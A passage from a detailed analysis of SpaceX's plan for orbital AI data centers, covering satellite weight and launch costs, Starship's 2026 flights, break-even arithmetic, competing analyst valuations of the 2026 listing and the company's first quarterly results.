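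At SpaceX's ratio of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, the whole 120-kilowatt AI1 satellite would weigh 1.2 tons, less than an Nvidia rack of about the same power, which weighs roughly 1.4 tons. Much of the rack's weight is steel and plumbing that a satellite could do without, but the satellite would also need panels, radiators, pumps and lasers. A ratio of 20 kilograms per kilowatt looks ambitious but conceivable, and would double the launches to 20,000 a year. A ratio of 40, near the low end of Turyshev's range, would require 40,000.

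### Starship in December 2026

In its prospectus, SpaceX expected Starship to start delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026. Starship did so in September, meeting the earliest milestone in the prospectus.

| Flight | Date in 2026 | V3 Starlinks carried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | May 22 | None | First flight of the current version of the rocket, also called V3 |
| 13 | July 24 | 20 | Suborbital flight |
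| 14 | September | 26 planned | First Starship to reach orbit |
| 15 | November 13–14 | 26 | 14 orbits, first catch of the upper stage, booster lost |
| 16 | December 16 at the earliest | | |

Flight 14 came down after little more than three hours, although Wall (2026), in *SpaceX's next Starship launch will lift off on Sept. 22*, had reported that it would last about 10. On Flight 15, according to Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Catches a Starship*, the tower at Starbase, SpaceX's launch site in Texas, caught the returning upper stage between two mechanical arms. The booster was out of position for its own catch, so its guidance system sent it into the Gulf.

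SpaceX has recovered both stages, but never on the same flight. It has caught three boosters and flew two of them again in 2025. Smith noted in *Starship IFT-15 is in Orbit* (2026) that it had not tried another catch since Flight 8, so it has yet to recover a booster of the current version. No upper stage has flown twice, and Flight 16 will use a new one. Low launch costs depend on flying both stages many times with little repair between flights, which SpaceX has only begun to test.

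At 2 tons per satellite, Flight 15 carried about 52 tons, roughly half of Starship's stated capacity. Launch frequency is much further from the goal. Lausson (2026), in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*, reported that a December 16 launch would come 33 days after the previous one, the shortest gap so far.

Launch permits also limit what SpaceX can do in the next few years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, allows 25 Starship flights a year from Starbase. SpaceX has asked for up to 100 and later 456, according to the FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026). If every flight carried 100 tons of AI satellites and nothing else, those limits would allow the following additions each year:

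| Launches a year from Starbase | Status | Compute at 10 kg per kilowatt | Compute at 40 kg per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Allowed now | 250 megawatts | 63 megawatts |
| 100 | Proposed, first phase | 1 gigawatt | 250 megawatts |
| 456 | Proposed, second phase | 4.6 gigawatts | 1.1 gigawatts |

Even if Starbase flew 456 launches a year, SpaceX would need about 22 equally busy sites to reach 10,000 launches a year. Musk has spoken of thousands of launches a year from at least three sites: Starbase, the Kennedy Space Center in Florida and a newly announced one in Louisiana. The government is inclined to help, and in July the FAA moved to ease environmental reviews for commercial launches (Pawlyk, 2026, *FAA seeks to ease environmental reviews for commercial space launches*).

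Starbase is also in the wrong place for the best orbits. The FAA notice gives launch directions from northeast to east-southeast, over the Gulf. Rockets launched in those directions reach orbits tilted at most about 55 degrees to the equator, unless they make a turn that uses a lot of extra fuel. The dawn-dusk orbit, with its nearly constant sunlight, is tilted about 98 degrees. SpaceX could launch its 30-degree satellites from Texas but would have to launch the dawn-dusk ones from somewhere else.

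### What a kilogram costs to launch

Independent estimates of launch costs range from a small part of the total to a prohibitive one, mainly because they assume different weights and prices. Van Berkel accepts SpaceX's 10 kilograms per kilowatt and an expected Starship price of $200 per kilogram. Launching a gigawatt of capacity would then cost $2 billion, which is small compared with the $35 billion to $60 billion it costs to build a gigawatt on Earth. Turyshev uses about 40 kilograms per kilowatt and today's Falcon 9 price, and finds that launch alone costs several times too much for the plan to be viable.

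| Launch price per kilogram | 10 kg per kilowatt | 20 kg per kilowatt | 40 kg per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,600 (Falcon 9 today) | $36 billion | $72 billion | $144 billion |
| $1,000 | $10 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| $200 | $2 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion |

The table gives the cost of launching one gigawatt, excluding the cost of the satellites and chips. At today's launch price, even the lightest satellites would cost about as much to launch as a complete data center costs to build on the ground.

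Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that SpaceX's launch price per kilogram had fallen by about 20 percent each time the total mass it had launched doubled. If that continued, the price would reach $200 around 2035, after SpaceX had launched another 370,000 tons. That is about 1,800 Starship flights carrying 200 tons each, or 3,700 carrying 100 tons.

The estimate depends heavily on its starting point. Launching another 370,000 tons would double SpaceX's total to date a little under six times. If the price falls 20 percent with each doubling, six doublings would take Falcon 9's $3,600 down to about $1,000. Google's team apparently reached $200 by starting its curve from the much cheaper Falcon Heavy, SpaceX's larger rocket, which first flew in 2018. The team warns against relying too heavily on Falcon data to predict Starship's prices.

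Its other method, based on the cost of building and fueling the rocket, is more favorable to SpaceX. It gives a cost of about $460 per kilogram if SpaceX threw away every Starship, and less than $15 if it used every part 100 times. SpaceX would also pay its own costs rather than the price it charges customers. If both stages prove durable, $200 per kilogram looks attainable, possibly well before 2035.

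Launch prices fall with volume, and the AI satellites that depend on lower prices would also provide the volume, which helps SpaceX. At a million tons a year, SpaceX would launch Google's 370,000 tons in less than five months. But it would have to pay for the early, expensive launches before prices fell.

### A break-even case

Under Turyshev's test, building and launching a satellite must cost no more than the building, power equipment and cooling it replaces on Earth. He leaves out the chips because data centers need them in orbit and on the ground. If ground infrastructure costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt and satellites weigh 40 kilograms per kilowatt, SpaceX could spend at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on building and launching combined.

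That comparison omits the electricity a data center on Earth has to buy, which is unfair to orbit. It also treats the building as if it lasted no longer than the satellite, which is unfair to the ground. The following case includes both, for one kilowatt of computing over five years:

- The ground facility costs $12,300, the benchmark SpaceX cited in its first draft, and lasts 15 years. A third of that is $4,100.
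- Running it costs $900 a year, from van Berkel's figures, or $4,500 in all. Electricity accounts for $3,000 of this.
- The satellite lasts five years, and its share of ground stations and staff costs nothing.
- Chips cost $35,000 in either place. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that his company's products account for about that much per kilowatt.

Excluding chips and interest, the ground facility costs $8,600 per kilowatt over the five years. To break even, SpaceX must build and launch the satellite for the same amount. At 20 kilograms per kilowatt, that is $430 per kilogram.

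| Most SpaceX could spend per kilogram, building and launch combined | 10 kg per kilowatt | 20 kg per kilowatt | 40 kg per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case above | $860 | $430 | $215 |
| Electricity on Earth costs twice as much | $1,160 | $580 | $290 |
| Chips and satellite are useful for three years | $520 | $260 | $130 |
| 5% of satellites fail each year | $360 | $180 | $90 |
| 10% of satellites fail each year | None | None | None |

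Present costs are far above these limits. SpaceX charges $3,600 per kilogram to launch on Falcon 9, and outside estimates suggest that an 800-kilogram Starlink v2 mini costs very roughly $1 million to build, or $1,250 per kilogram. Together these are about eleven times the $430 limit. If Starship brought the launch price down to $200, SpaceX would have only $230 per kilogram left to build the satellite, less than a fifth of what a Starlink seems to cost. Panels and radiators should be cheaper by weight than a Starlink's antennas and electronics, but the cost of building the satellite is still a problem that much of the attention to launch prices overlooks.

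The price of power matters less than Musk's arguments suggest, since doubling it raises the limit by only about a third. A satellite's lifetime matters more, because when a satellite fails, its chips are lost too. Turyshev calculated that if a tenth of satellites failed each year, each unit of computing delivered over five years would cost 27 percent more. With $35,000 of chips on board, that extra cost is more than SpaceX could save by moving data centers to orbit, even if it could build and launch the satellites for nothing.

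The table somewhat overstates the disadvantage of orbit because it assumes that technicians on Earth keep every chip running at no extra cost. Starlink's record also suggests that SpaceX could keep yearly failures well below 10 percent, although Starlink satellites do not carry racks of chips designed for air-conditioned buildings.

### Chips and Terafab

Chips make up about four-fifths of the $43,600 total cost in the ground case. Free sunlight would save the $3,000 spent on electricity, or 7 percent. If the satellites and launches were also free, a data center in orbit would be only 20 percent cheaper than one on the ground.

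Estimates of the chips' share differ. Van Berkel's breakdown, which relies partly on data from the research group Epoch AI, puts computing hardware at $12 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, about the same as electrical equipment. If he is right, the ground facility costs more than the $12,300 used here, and the limit at 20 kilograms per kilowatt rises from $430 to about $725. SpaceX's own construction cost in Memphis, $2.7 million per megawatt, would lower the limit to $270, because cheaper construction on Earth leaves less to gain by moving to orbit.

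At the scale SpaceX describes, chips would cost much more than launches. Chips for 100 gigawatts would cost $3.5 trillion a year at Huang's figure, about 40 times what the public offering raised. Launching the satellites would cost $200 billion a year if SpaceX met its targets for weight and price.

Terafab, SpaceX's chip-making project with Tesla and Intel, is meant to lower the price of chips and increase their supply. Nvidia keeps more than 70 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, so a company that made its own chips could in principle get them for much less. SpaceX could also design its chips for space, making them more tolerant of radiation and heat.

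Terafab would not by itself make orbit a better place for data centers than the ground, because cheaper chips would help data centers in Memphis too. But it would make orbit less risky, since SpaceX would lose less money with each failed satellite. If chips cost half as much and 10 percent of satellites failed each year, orbit could compete at a launch price of about $150 per kilogram, assuming 20 kilograms per kilowatt. Without the cheaper chips, no launch price would be low enough at that failure rate. Halving the cost of chips would also raise the share of ground costs that goes to buildings and electricity from a fifth to a third.

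Terafab is unlikely to supply chips for the first satellites. A factory for advanced chips usually takes several years to build, and then more time to produce chips reliably. Tesla designs chips but pays others to make them, and SpaceX has never mass-produced advanced processors. Intel has, though it has struggled for years to keep up with the industry leader, TSMC of Taiwan. SpaceX will probably buy the chips for the satellites it hopes to launch in 2028, and it told investors that it had no long-term contracts for those chips.

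### What it is worth to avoid the grid

The best argument for orbital data centers is that SpaceX might be able to switch them on sooner than data centers on the ground. Turyshev cites projections that American data centers will use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2028, up from 176 in 2023. That growth would require an additional 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts of average power each year. He argues that the country is less short of energy than of grid connections, transmission lines and equipment, all of which can take years to obtain.

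Delay is very expensive at current rents. Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year for perhaps 500 megawatts, or $30,000 per kilowatt. After about $9,000 a year for chips, buildings and running costs, roughly $21,000 is left. A satellite that started work a year before the ground alternative would earn that amount per kilowatt in the extra year, more than twice the $8,600 it could save over five years by replacing a building. In the break-even case, for a satellite weighing 20 kilograms per kilowatt, the extra income would raise the most that launch could cost from $430 to about $1,500 per kilogram, a price a working Starship could plausibly meet.

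But high rents also make expensive power on Earth worth buying. Tripling the cost of electricity would add $1,200 a year per kilowatt, a small part of that $21,000. SpaceX has already taken this approach in Memphis, where it installed gas turbines and started up in months. Its rivals can also install turbines, although the makers have long waiting lists, or they can build where power is available. Orbital data centers would be faster to deploy only if the power shortage lasts into the 2030s and is so severe that companies cannot get around it by paying more.

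Even strong demand may not require 100 gigawatts a year from one company. That is more than ten times the upper projection for yearly growth in American data center power, and van Berkel notes that forecasts of worldwide AI construction in 2030 are also well below 100 gigawatts. His comparison of networks supports the view that orbital data centers are better suited to inference than to training.

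Turyshev considers two smaller markets more promising at first: processing data that satellites collect, and computing inside an existing communications network. SpaceX mostly plans to provide general computing for people on Earth, which is harder, though it already has Starlink to carry the data.

SpaceX's history is a good reason not to dismiss the plan. Many in the launch industry doubted that reusing boosters would save money, but SpaceX went from 8 launches in 2016, the year after its first booster landing, to 170 in 2025. It also built more than 10,000 Starlinks when no other company had operated a constellation of even 1,000 satellites. Starship is now beginning to take over Starlink launches. V3 Starlinks are too large for Falcon 9, and in November, for the first time in four years, SpaceX flew no Starlink missions on that rocket, according to *A vision of the future* (Wall, 2026).

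The same history suggests a slower schedule than Musk's. If Starship's launches grew from the five expected in 2026 as quickly as Falcon's did, it would make about 100 flights in 2035. Those flights could carry a gigawatt of orbital compute that year if the satellites met SpaceX's target weight, and less if they were heavier. Starship's launches could grow faster than Falcon's, because SpaceX designed it for quick reuse and has its own cargo to launch. But even if SpaceX launched twice as much mass each year as the year before, starting from its 2025 total, it would not reach a million tons a year until about 2034.

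The first AI satellites could fly much sooner than that. Starship can already put tens of tons into low orbit, and these satellites do not need the in-orbit refueling that SpaceX has yet to demonstrate for its Moon missions. A small fleet in 2028 is plausible if Starship keeps improving at its present rate and the satellites' cooling works. The fleet would probably cost more than the same computing on Earth, and computing in orbit is unlikely to become cheaper before the mid-2030s.

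## What the valuation models assume

Analysts disagree about whether SpaceX's $1.77 trillion price depends on data centers in orbit, largely because they value Starlink differently. Morgan Stanley's analysts value Starlink and the launch business highly enough that those two alone would justify the price. Morningstar's analysts value them at less than a third of the price, and could reach it only by assuming that orbital data centers are very likely to be a great success.

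### Valuing a company by its parts

Most of these estimates use a method called discounted cash flow. The analyst forecasts how much cash a business will produce each year and counts distant cash for less, because investors could earn a return elsewhere while they wait:

Value today = future cash ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

Here r is the yearly return investors want and n is the number of years. If r is 9 percent, $100 received in ten years is worth $42 today. For a company with several businesses, an analyst can value each one separately, add up those values and the company's cash, and subtract its debt.

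The same arithmetic can start with the price and work back to what AI must earn. A generous value for Starlink and launch would be $1 trillion, the February merger's valuation of SpaceX without xAI. That is about 65 times those businesses' 2025 sales. The offering added about $75 billion in cash, and SpaceX's earlier cash and debt roughly cancel out. AI would then have to be worth the remaining $695 billion.

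1. Suppose the AI business pays out nothing for ten years and investors want 9 percent a year. It must be worth $695 billion × 2.37, or about $1,645 billion, in 2036.
2. If investors then pay 20 times yearly profit, a common multiple for a mature company, AI must earn $82 billion after tax.
3. With tax at 25 percent, that takes $110 billion of operating profit.
4. If a quarter of revenue is operating profit, AI needs sales of about $440 billion a year.

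| Value given to Starlink and launch | Left for AI | AI operating profit needed in 2036 | AI revenue needed at a 25% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $611 billion (Morningstar's first estimate) | $1,084 billion | $171 billion | $680 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $695 billion | $110 billion | $440 billion |
| $1,500 billion | $195 billion | $31 billion | $120 billion |

Sales of $440 billion would be 17 times the yearly rent from Anthropic and Google. SpaceX could in principle reach that without AI satellites, by renting out about 15 gigawatts of computing capacity on the ground at Anthropic's current price or by winning 2 percent of the business software market it claims. But the example assumes that the AI business pays for its own growth. If the AI business first used up another $200 billion in today's money, the revenue needed would rise to about $565 billion.

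### A valuation without AI satellites

Among the well-known independent estimates, Aswath Damodaran's came closest to the offering price. In April, before SpaceX had published any accounts, Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, valued the company at $1.22 trillion in *To Trillion(s) and Beyond*. After reading the prospectus, he arrived at almost the same value for the businesses in *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation* (2026) and added the cash from the offering, for a total of about $1.3 trillion, or $100 a share.

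His method is to tell a story about each business and turn it into a market size, a market share and a profit margin for about ten years ahead. His April forecasts, with the changes he made in June, give the following picture:

| Business | Revenue in 2036 | Operating margin | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | $70 billion | 45% | $32 billion |
| Starlink | $120 billion | 60% | $72 billion |
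| AI | $160 billion | 25% | $40 billion |
| Ventures not yet started | $50 billion | 30% | $15 billion |

AI brings in the most revenue but only a quarter of the profit. It probably accounts for less than a quarter of the value because it also needs the most investment. After reading the prospectus, Damodaran was persuaded that SpaceX would compete for business customers, so he doubled his target for AI revenue. He also cut his target margin from 45 percent to 25 percent because the prospectus showed AI profit margins falling. Together, the two changes raise his target for yearly AI profit only slightly, from $36 billion to $40 billion.

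Damodaran does not forecast orbital data centers separately. The AI revenue in his model comes from selling AI products and services, mainly to businesses, and his valuation would change little if SpaceX abandoned the orbital data centers. It is therefore the clearest case of a trillion-dollar valuation that does not depend on them, and it is about a quarter below the offering price.

He treated his estimate as very uncertain. In April he ran ten thousand simulations with varying inputs, and $1.75 trillion fell within the range of results, though he thought buyers at that price would have little or nothing left to gain. Cape Fear Advisors objected that he had set the probability of failure at zero, even though SpaceX resembles young companies that use up cash. Each 10 percent chance of shareholders losing everything would lower his estimate by about $130 billion. Such a loss is unlikely while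 Starlink is profitable, but heavy borrowing for AI would make it more likely.

### Where orbit makes the difference

Morningstar, an investment research firm, first valued SpaceX at $780 billion. According to Quartz (2026), launch and Starlink made up $611 billion of this and AI $170 billion. A week later, *One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors* (Owens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presented the fuller model, which valued the shares at $63 each, or about $830 billion in total, including the money from the offering.

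The valuation models forecast three futures for AI and weighted each by its probability. "MVP" stands for minimum viable product, a version that works well enough to sell.

| | No Go | MVP | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital data centers | SpaceX gives up around 2028 | About 4% of AI computing capacity | 20% of AI computing capacity by 2040 |
| Capacity in orbit, 2035 | None | 2.4 gigawatts | 11.6 gigawatts |
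| AI revenue, 2035 | $7.7 billion | $75 billion | $253 billion |
| Value of the AI business | −$82 billion | $284 billion | $1,370 billion |
| Value of one SpaceX share | $41 | $70 | $154 |
| Probability | 43% | 50% | 7% |

The valuation gives AI a 43 percent chance of failure, at a value of −$82 billion, a 50 percent chance of the MVP case, at $284 billion, and a 7 percent chance of the Moonshot case, at $1.37 trillion. The weighted average is about $203 billion. Even in the Moonshot case, SpaceX as a whole is worth $1.97 trillion, only 14 percent more per share than the $135 buyers paid in June. To arrive at $135 with no chance of failure, an investor would have to give Moonshot a probability of 77 percent and MVP 23 percent.

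Morningstar's *When Unicorns Fly* (2026) attributes all of the AI business's positive value to orbital computing. It reports that no outcome tested for Grok meaningfully changed the value of the AI business, and it treats X as immaterial. If orbital computing were certain to fail, Morningstar would value the shares at $41 instead of $63, so orbital computing accounts for about a third of its valuation.

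That result depends on a very pessimistic view of ground-based computing. In the No Go case, AI revenue peaks at $22.7 billion in 2028 and then falls by two-thirds. A company that abandoned its satellites could instead spend the money on more data centers like those in Memphis, as long as customers wanted them. Replacing the negative value with zero would add only about $35 billion to the weighted total, though, so this assumption doesn't explain the gap between Morningstar's valuation and the offering price.

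Other assumptions in the model are generous. All three cases assume that Starship works and flies 340 times in 2035, more than three times as often as it would if its launches grew as fast as Falcon's did. The analysts also give orbital data centers a 57 percent chance of at least moderate commercial success. In the MVP and Moonshot cases, a gigawatt in orbit brings in $19 billion to $20 billion a year in 2035, about two-thirds of what Anthropic pays now, during a shortage. The Moonshot figures are also inconsistent. The 59,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each would provide 5.9 gigawatts, about half the capacity the analysts count.

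### The forecasts of the banks that sold the shares

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led the underwriters, the banks that sold the shares. Forecasts from both reached the press during the roadshow, and both published longer research notes on July 7, when the waiting period for underwriters' analysts ended. Their figures for Starlink differ from Morningstar's almost as widely as their figures for AI do.

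| | Starlink revenue | AI revenue | Value or target per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, 2025 | $11.4 billion | $3.2 billion | |
| Morningstar, MVP case | $80 billion in 2035 | $75 billion in 2035 | $63 (all cases, weighted) |
| Damodaran | $120 billion in 2036 | $160 billion in 2036 | About $100 |
| Goldman Sachs | $144 billion in 2030 | $322 billion in 2030 | $205 |
| Morgan Stanley | $121 billion in 2030, $688 billion in 2040 | $190 billion in 2030, $2.6 trillion in 2040 | $300 |

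The banks' targets are prices they expect in a year or more, so they are not strictly comparable with the other two.

Goldman expected SpaceX's total revenue to reach $474 billion in 2030, according to a Financial Times report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Goldman Sachs Predicts SpaceX Revenue Will Surge 100X By 2030* (2026). Rockets would bring in only $8.3 billion of that, according to Stocktwits' *SpaceX's AI Revenue Could Eclipse Starlink*. Nearly all the AI growth in Goldman's forecast comes after 2027, with AI revenue rising ninefold in three years from $34.5 billion.

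The July note indicates how Goldman expects that to happen. *Wall Street on SpaceX*, in the newsletter fasterplease, quotes a forecast of about 2,750 Starship launches in 2030, with 175,000 AI satellites in orbit by the end of that year. The satellites would provide 26 gigawatts of computing capacity, nearly three times what Goldman expects SpaceX to have on the ground, so about three-quarters of the company's capacity would be in space by then. Goldman's main forecast has more than twice as much capacity in orbit in 2030 as Morningstar's best case has in 2035.

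Goldman expects a gigawatt in orbit to cost $15 billion to $20 billion, compared with $28 billion to $32 billion on the ground. Part of that saving depends on cheaper chips from Terafab. If Goldman applied the lower chip costs only to the satellites, it has overstated the advantage of orbit.

Morgan Stanley's forecast starts lower and extends much further. In June, Commersant, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the bank expected revenue of about $330 billion in 2030 and $3.4 trillion in 2040. The July note gives $319 billion and $3.3 trillion. The 2040 figure is roughly France's current annual GDP. Reaching it would require SpaceX's revenue to grow about 26 percent a year from 2030 to 2040, starting from a size few companies have ever reached.

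Morgan Stanley values each part of SpaceX separately, using discounted cash flow. According to Saxo's *Bull vs Bear*, the bank's $300 target includes $128 a share for Connectivity, $152 for AI sold to businesses and only $8 for Space, because SpaceX uses most of its rockets for its own satellites. Space and Connectivity together come to $136, a dollar more than the offering price. If those two estimates are right, investors who bought at the offering price in June paid nothing for the AI business.

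Starlink, the supposedly safer half of Morgan Stanley's valuation, also includes a large bet on how the business will change. The analysts expect its revenue to reach 60 times the 2025 figure by 2040, with about 34 percent coming from connected robots, a category that includes self-driving cars and drones. They expect 2.2 billion such machines worldwide.

The two banks also disagree about when orbital computing will matter. Evans (2026), in *SpaceX*, reports that Morgan Stanley expects 375 Starship launches in 2030, about a seventh as many as Goldman expects. If every flight carried 100 tons of AI satellites at SpaceX's target weight, they would add less than 4 gigawatts that year. Most of Morgan Stanley's $190 billion of AI revenue in 2030 must therefore come from ground-based computing and software.

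By 2040 the bank expects 365 gigawatts in orbit. At SpaceX's target weight, that much capacity would weigh 3.65 million tons. Morgan Stanley forecasts 6,019 launches in 2040, and if the number rises steadily from 375 in 2030, Starship will fly about 24,000 times in those eleven years. At 150 tons a flight, it could lift about 3.5 million tons, which is not quite enough for the AI satellites and leaves nothing for Starlink or for replacing satellites that wear out. The forecast works only if Starship carries more than that or the satellites weigh less than SpaceX itself hopes. (Evans gives the bank's forecast for 2040 as 88,000 tons to orbit, or 15 tons a launch, which looks like a slip for 880,000.)

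Other underwriters also rely on orbital capacity in their valuations. JPMorgan, which has a price target of $225, expects 75 gigawatts in orbit by the end of 2031, after more than 7,000 launches. It titled one passage of its note "Everything Depends on Starship".

### Three businesses called AI

These analysts' "AI" forecasts combine three businesses with very different risks. SpaceX already rents out computing capacity on the ground, and it sells AI software, chiefly Grok and Cursor, against stronger competitors. The third business, orbital data centers, does not exist yet.

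| | Rented computing on the ground | AI software | Orbital data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damodaran | Raises revenue in the next few years | Main source of AI revenue | No separate forecast |
| Morningstar | Fades after 2028 if orbit fails | Hardly affects the value | About a third of the $63 |
| Goldman Sachs | About 9 gigawatts by the end of 2030 | Included in the $322 billion | 26 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |
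| Morgan Stanley | Main source of growth in the near term | Grows in importance over time | From 2028, reaching 365 gigawatts in 2040 |

Morgan Stanley's near-term forecasts give the best idea of how large the software business might become. AllMind AI's *Morgan Stanley Says SpaceX Is Worth $300 Per Share* reports that the bank expects Cursor's annualized sales to rise from about $4 billion in June 2026 to $33 billion in 2028. Pixel Envy's *Morgan Stanley Says the ‘Space’ in SpaceX Is Worth About $8 Per* reports that the bank expects AI for businesses to bring in $17 billion in 2026, while the older products, X and Grok, together bring in slightly less than Twitter did in 2021.

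Software and ground computing could thus support Morgan Stanley's forecast of AI revenue for several years, but probably not its valuation. The bank does not expect SpaceX as a whole to take in more cash than it spends before 2035. Most of the $152 a share for business AI must therefore come from profits after that date, when the bank expects computing to be cheaper in orbit. In the bank's pessimistic case, in which Starship slips to 2029 and AI disappoints, the shares are worth $75, nearly all of it from Space and Connectivity.

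Some supporters rely less on the satellites. Tim Horan of Oppenheimer, quoted in *The first Wall Street firms are out with their SpaceX recommendations*, called computing on the ground a "bridge (and possible back-up plan)". In the same article, Pierre Ferragu of New Street Research forecast revenue of $195 billion in 2030, less than half of Goldman's figure, but still set a price target of $165, above the offering price.

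### Ninety-five times sales

A simpler way to check the price is to compare the company's valuation with its revenue. The IPO price valued SpaceX at 95 times its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. Owens and colleagues give 94 because they rounded the valuation to $1.75 trillion. A multiple of 67 also circulates, but it matches the $1.25 trillion valuation from the February merger and understates what buyers paid in June by almost a third.

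Other technology companies went public at much lower multiples. Owens and colleagues list 4 for Microsoft, 12 for Google, 17 for Tesla, 18 for Amazon and 22 for Meta. They also calculate that SpaceX would need an operating profit of about $284 billion by 2035 to give its buyers a return of 9.3 percent a year, if investors by then paid 20 times its profit. That is 75 times what SpaceX earned outside AI in 2025.

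Damodaran thinks a high multiple is a poor reason to reject a young company, because investors who follow that rule will own only mature and declining companies. He called the argument "lazy and unconvincing" and preferred to debate the size of the market and the margins. But he had also predicted in April that bullish analysts would divide the price by forecast revenue instead, which makes almost any price look modest. The offering price is 39 times sales on Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2026 and less than 4 times sales on Goldman's for 2030. The lower multiple is attractive only to investors who accept the forecast's assumption of 2,750 Starship launches a year.

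### The critics and the bulls

Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 American housing crash, told his subscribers that "nothing in that S-1 suggests it is worth $1 trillion", according to Westfield's *‘Big Short’ Michael Burry* (2026). He expected any rise in the shares to come from "hype and technicals". Shopifreaks (2026) reports that he also called current demand for AI a "false signal" and expected computing power to become a commodity. If he is right, the rents SpaceX collects in Memphis are a poor guide to what its satellites could earn in the 2030s.

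The economist Paul Krugman was harsher after the shares had risen, calling SpaceX "a $2.75 trillion meme stock" in *Hype and Glory*. A meme stock is one whose price depends on excitement among small investors. The research firm MoffettNathanson was milder, giving the shares a neutral rating and a price target of $131, just below the offering price, The Daily Upside reported.

Supporters answer that Burry looked for the value in the wrong place. Before the prospectus appeared, Damodaran said that its numbers were unlikely to change his estimate much because nearly all the value lay in future growth. His estimate barely moved after the prospectus came out. Bank of America's analysts described the businesses as a "powerful flywheel", in which cheap launches make satellite services possible and the cash from those services pays for more infrastructure. UBS argued that Starship would give SpaceX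 commercial control of access to space for a decade.

The flywheel argument fits Starlink's history well but fits AI much less well, because the banks forecast that SpaceX will spend far more on AI than Starlink can provide. Axios' *Why Wall Street is bullish on SpaceX* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects SpaceX to need about $84 billion a year from outside investors and lenders from 2027 to 2034. That is roughly the size of June's record offering every year for eight years. Goldman expects SpaceX to borrow about $270 billion by the end of 2030. Morgan Stanley lists access to this money among the greatest risks to its forecasts. If lenders hesitated, SpaceX could issue more shares, diluting existing shareholders, or build more slowly, delaying the profits that justify the price.

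### Who made the forecasts, and how few shares were for sale

The banks that will arrange this borrowing employ many of the analysts who recommend the shares. Axios pointed out that an analyst who advised selling could cost the bank many millions of dollars in future fees. Rules separate research from the part of a bank that sells shares, and the forecasts may be sincere, but none of the underwriters rated the shares neutral or negative. Their targets ranged from Stifel's $190 to Raymond James's $800, according to Fortune (2026). Morningstar, MoffettNathanson and New Street, which were not selling the shares, all published figures below $190.

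The spread among the underwriters' targets also suggests that such targets are imprecise. The two lead banks knew the company equally well, yet their targets were more than $1 trillion apart (Cabili, 2026, *Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley split on SpaceX stock by $1 trillion*).

The market price is a biased test of the models because SpaceX sold less than 5 percent of its shares, and agreements kept most other holders from selling for months. Suppose 1,000 people each want one share. If 950 of them think a share is worth $80 and 50 think it is worth $200, their average estimate is $86. If only 50 shares are for sale, the 50 optimists can buy them all, and the price can settle near $200.

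Pessimists can normally counter optimistic buyers by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. That is risky when few shares are available to borrow and enthusiasm may last. Several people who thought SpaceX was overpriced decided against betting on a fall. DeChesare, a financial writer whose detailed model suggested a value of about $500 billion, advised readers not to sell short, and Damodaran said he would not do it either. Burry considered put options, contracts that gain value when a share falls, but did not buy them. According to Oninvest, the right to sell at $100 until December 2028 cost about $25 when the shares traded around $212. A buyer who held the option to the end would have profited only if the price fell below $75, a drop of 65 percent.

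Nasdaq changed its rules so that SpaceX could join the Nasdaq 100 after 15 trading days, and funds that copy the index then had to buy the shares regardless of price. Owens and colleagues had expected the small supply of shares and this extra demand to support the price at first, and sales by employees and early investors to put downward pressure on it later.

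## What the results since the listing show

Between July and September 2026, SpaceX's first full quarter as a public company, its AI business overtook Starlink as its largest source of revenue and made an operating profit for the first time since the merger. The AI revenue came mainly from renting out chips on the ground. SpaceX has reported no revenue from computing in orbit.

### Two quarters of rapid growth

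SpaceX (2026) published its first-half results on August 4. Its third-quarter results followed on October 20, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) and ABC News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% as AI business grows* (2026) give the main figures.

| Billions of dollars, 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | 0.82 | 2.56 | 7.56 |
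| Connectivity revenue | 3.26 | 4.29 | 5.25 |
| Space revenue | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.77 |
| **Total revenue** | 4.69 | 7.81 | 14.58 |
| AI operating income | −2.47 | −1.26 | 0.43 |
| Connectivity operating income | 1.19 | 1.66 | 2.37 |
| Space operating income | −0.66 | −0.54 | −0.01 |
| **Total operating income** | −1.94 | −0.14 | 2.79 |
| Net profit | −4.28 | −0.54 | 4.40 |

AI revenue nearly tripled in three months and beat analysts' forecasts by more than $1 billion. Operating income was $431 million, only about 6 percent of that revenue, while Damodaran assumes that AI's operating margin will reach 25 percent by 2036. Google's full fee, which began in October, should raise the margin unless the cost of new data centers rises as fast.

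Space lost about $7 million, down from $542 million the quarter before, but this improvement may not last. Its revenue more than doubled between the second and third quarters of 2025, but had fallen back to $0.6 billion by early 2026.

SpaceX's net profit of $4.4 billion was $1.6 billion higher than its operating income, which is unusual for a company with large debts. Gerut gives both figures without explaining the gap. SpaceX earns interest on its cash, but it also paid $629 million in interest in the second quarter, so the two probably nearly cancel out. If so, more than $1 billion must have come from somewhere else. A rise in the price of bitcoin is an unlikely source, because SpaceX's holding was worth only $1.1 billion at the end of June.

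My best guess is tax, though this is speculation. SpaceX had accumulated $41.9 billion of losses by June, and a company can record a one-time gain when it becomes likely to use old losses to reduce future tax bills.

 

Buying Cursor could have triggered such a gain. Whatever the source, operating income is the better guide to how the business is doing. (Gerut also gives the loss a year earlier as $5.5 billion, where ABC News has $1.05 billion. The larger figure matches the loss attributable to shareholders for the first half of 2026, so it is probably a slip.)

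### Where the AI revenue comes from

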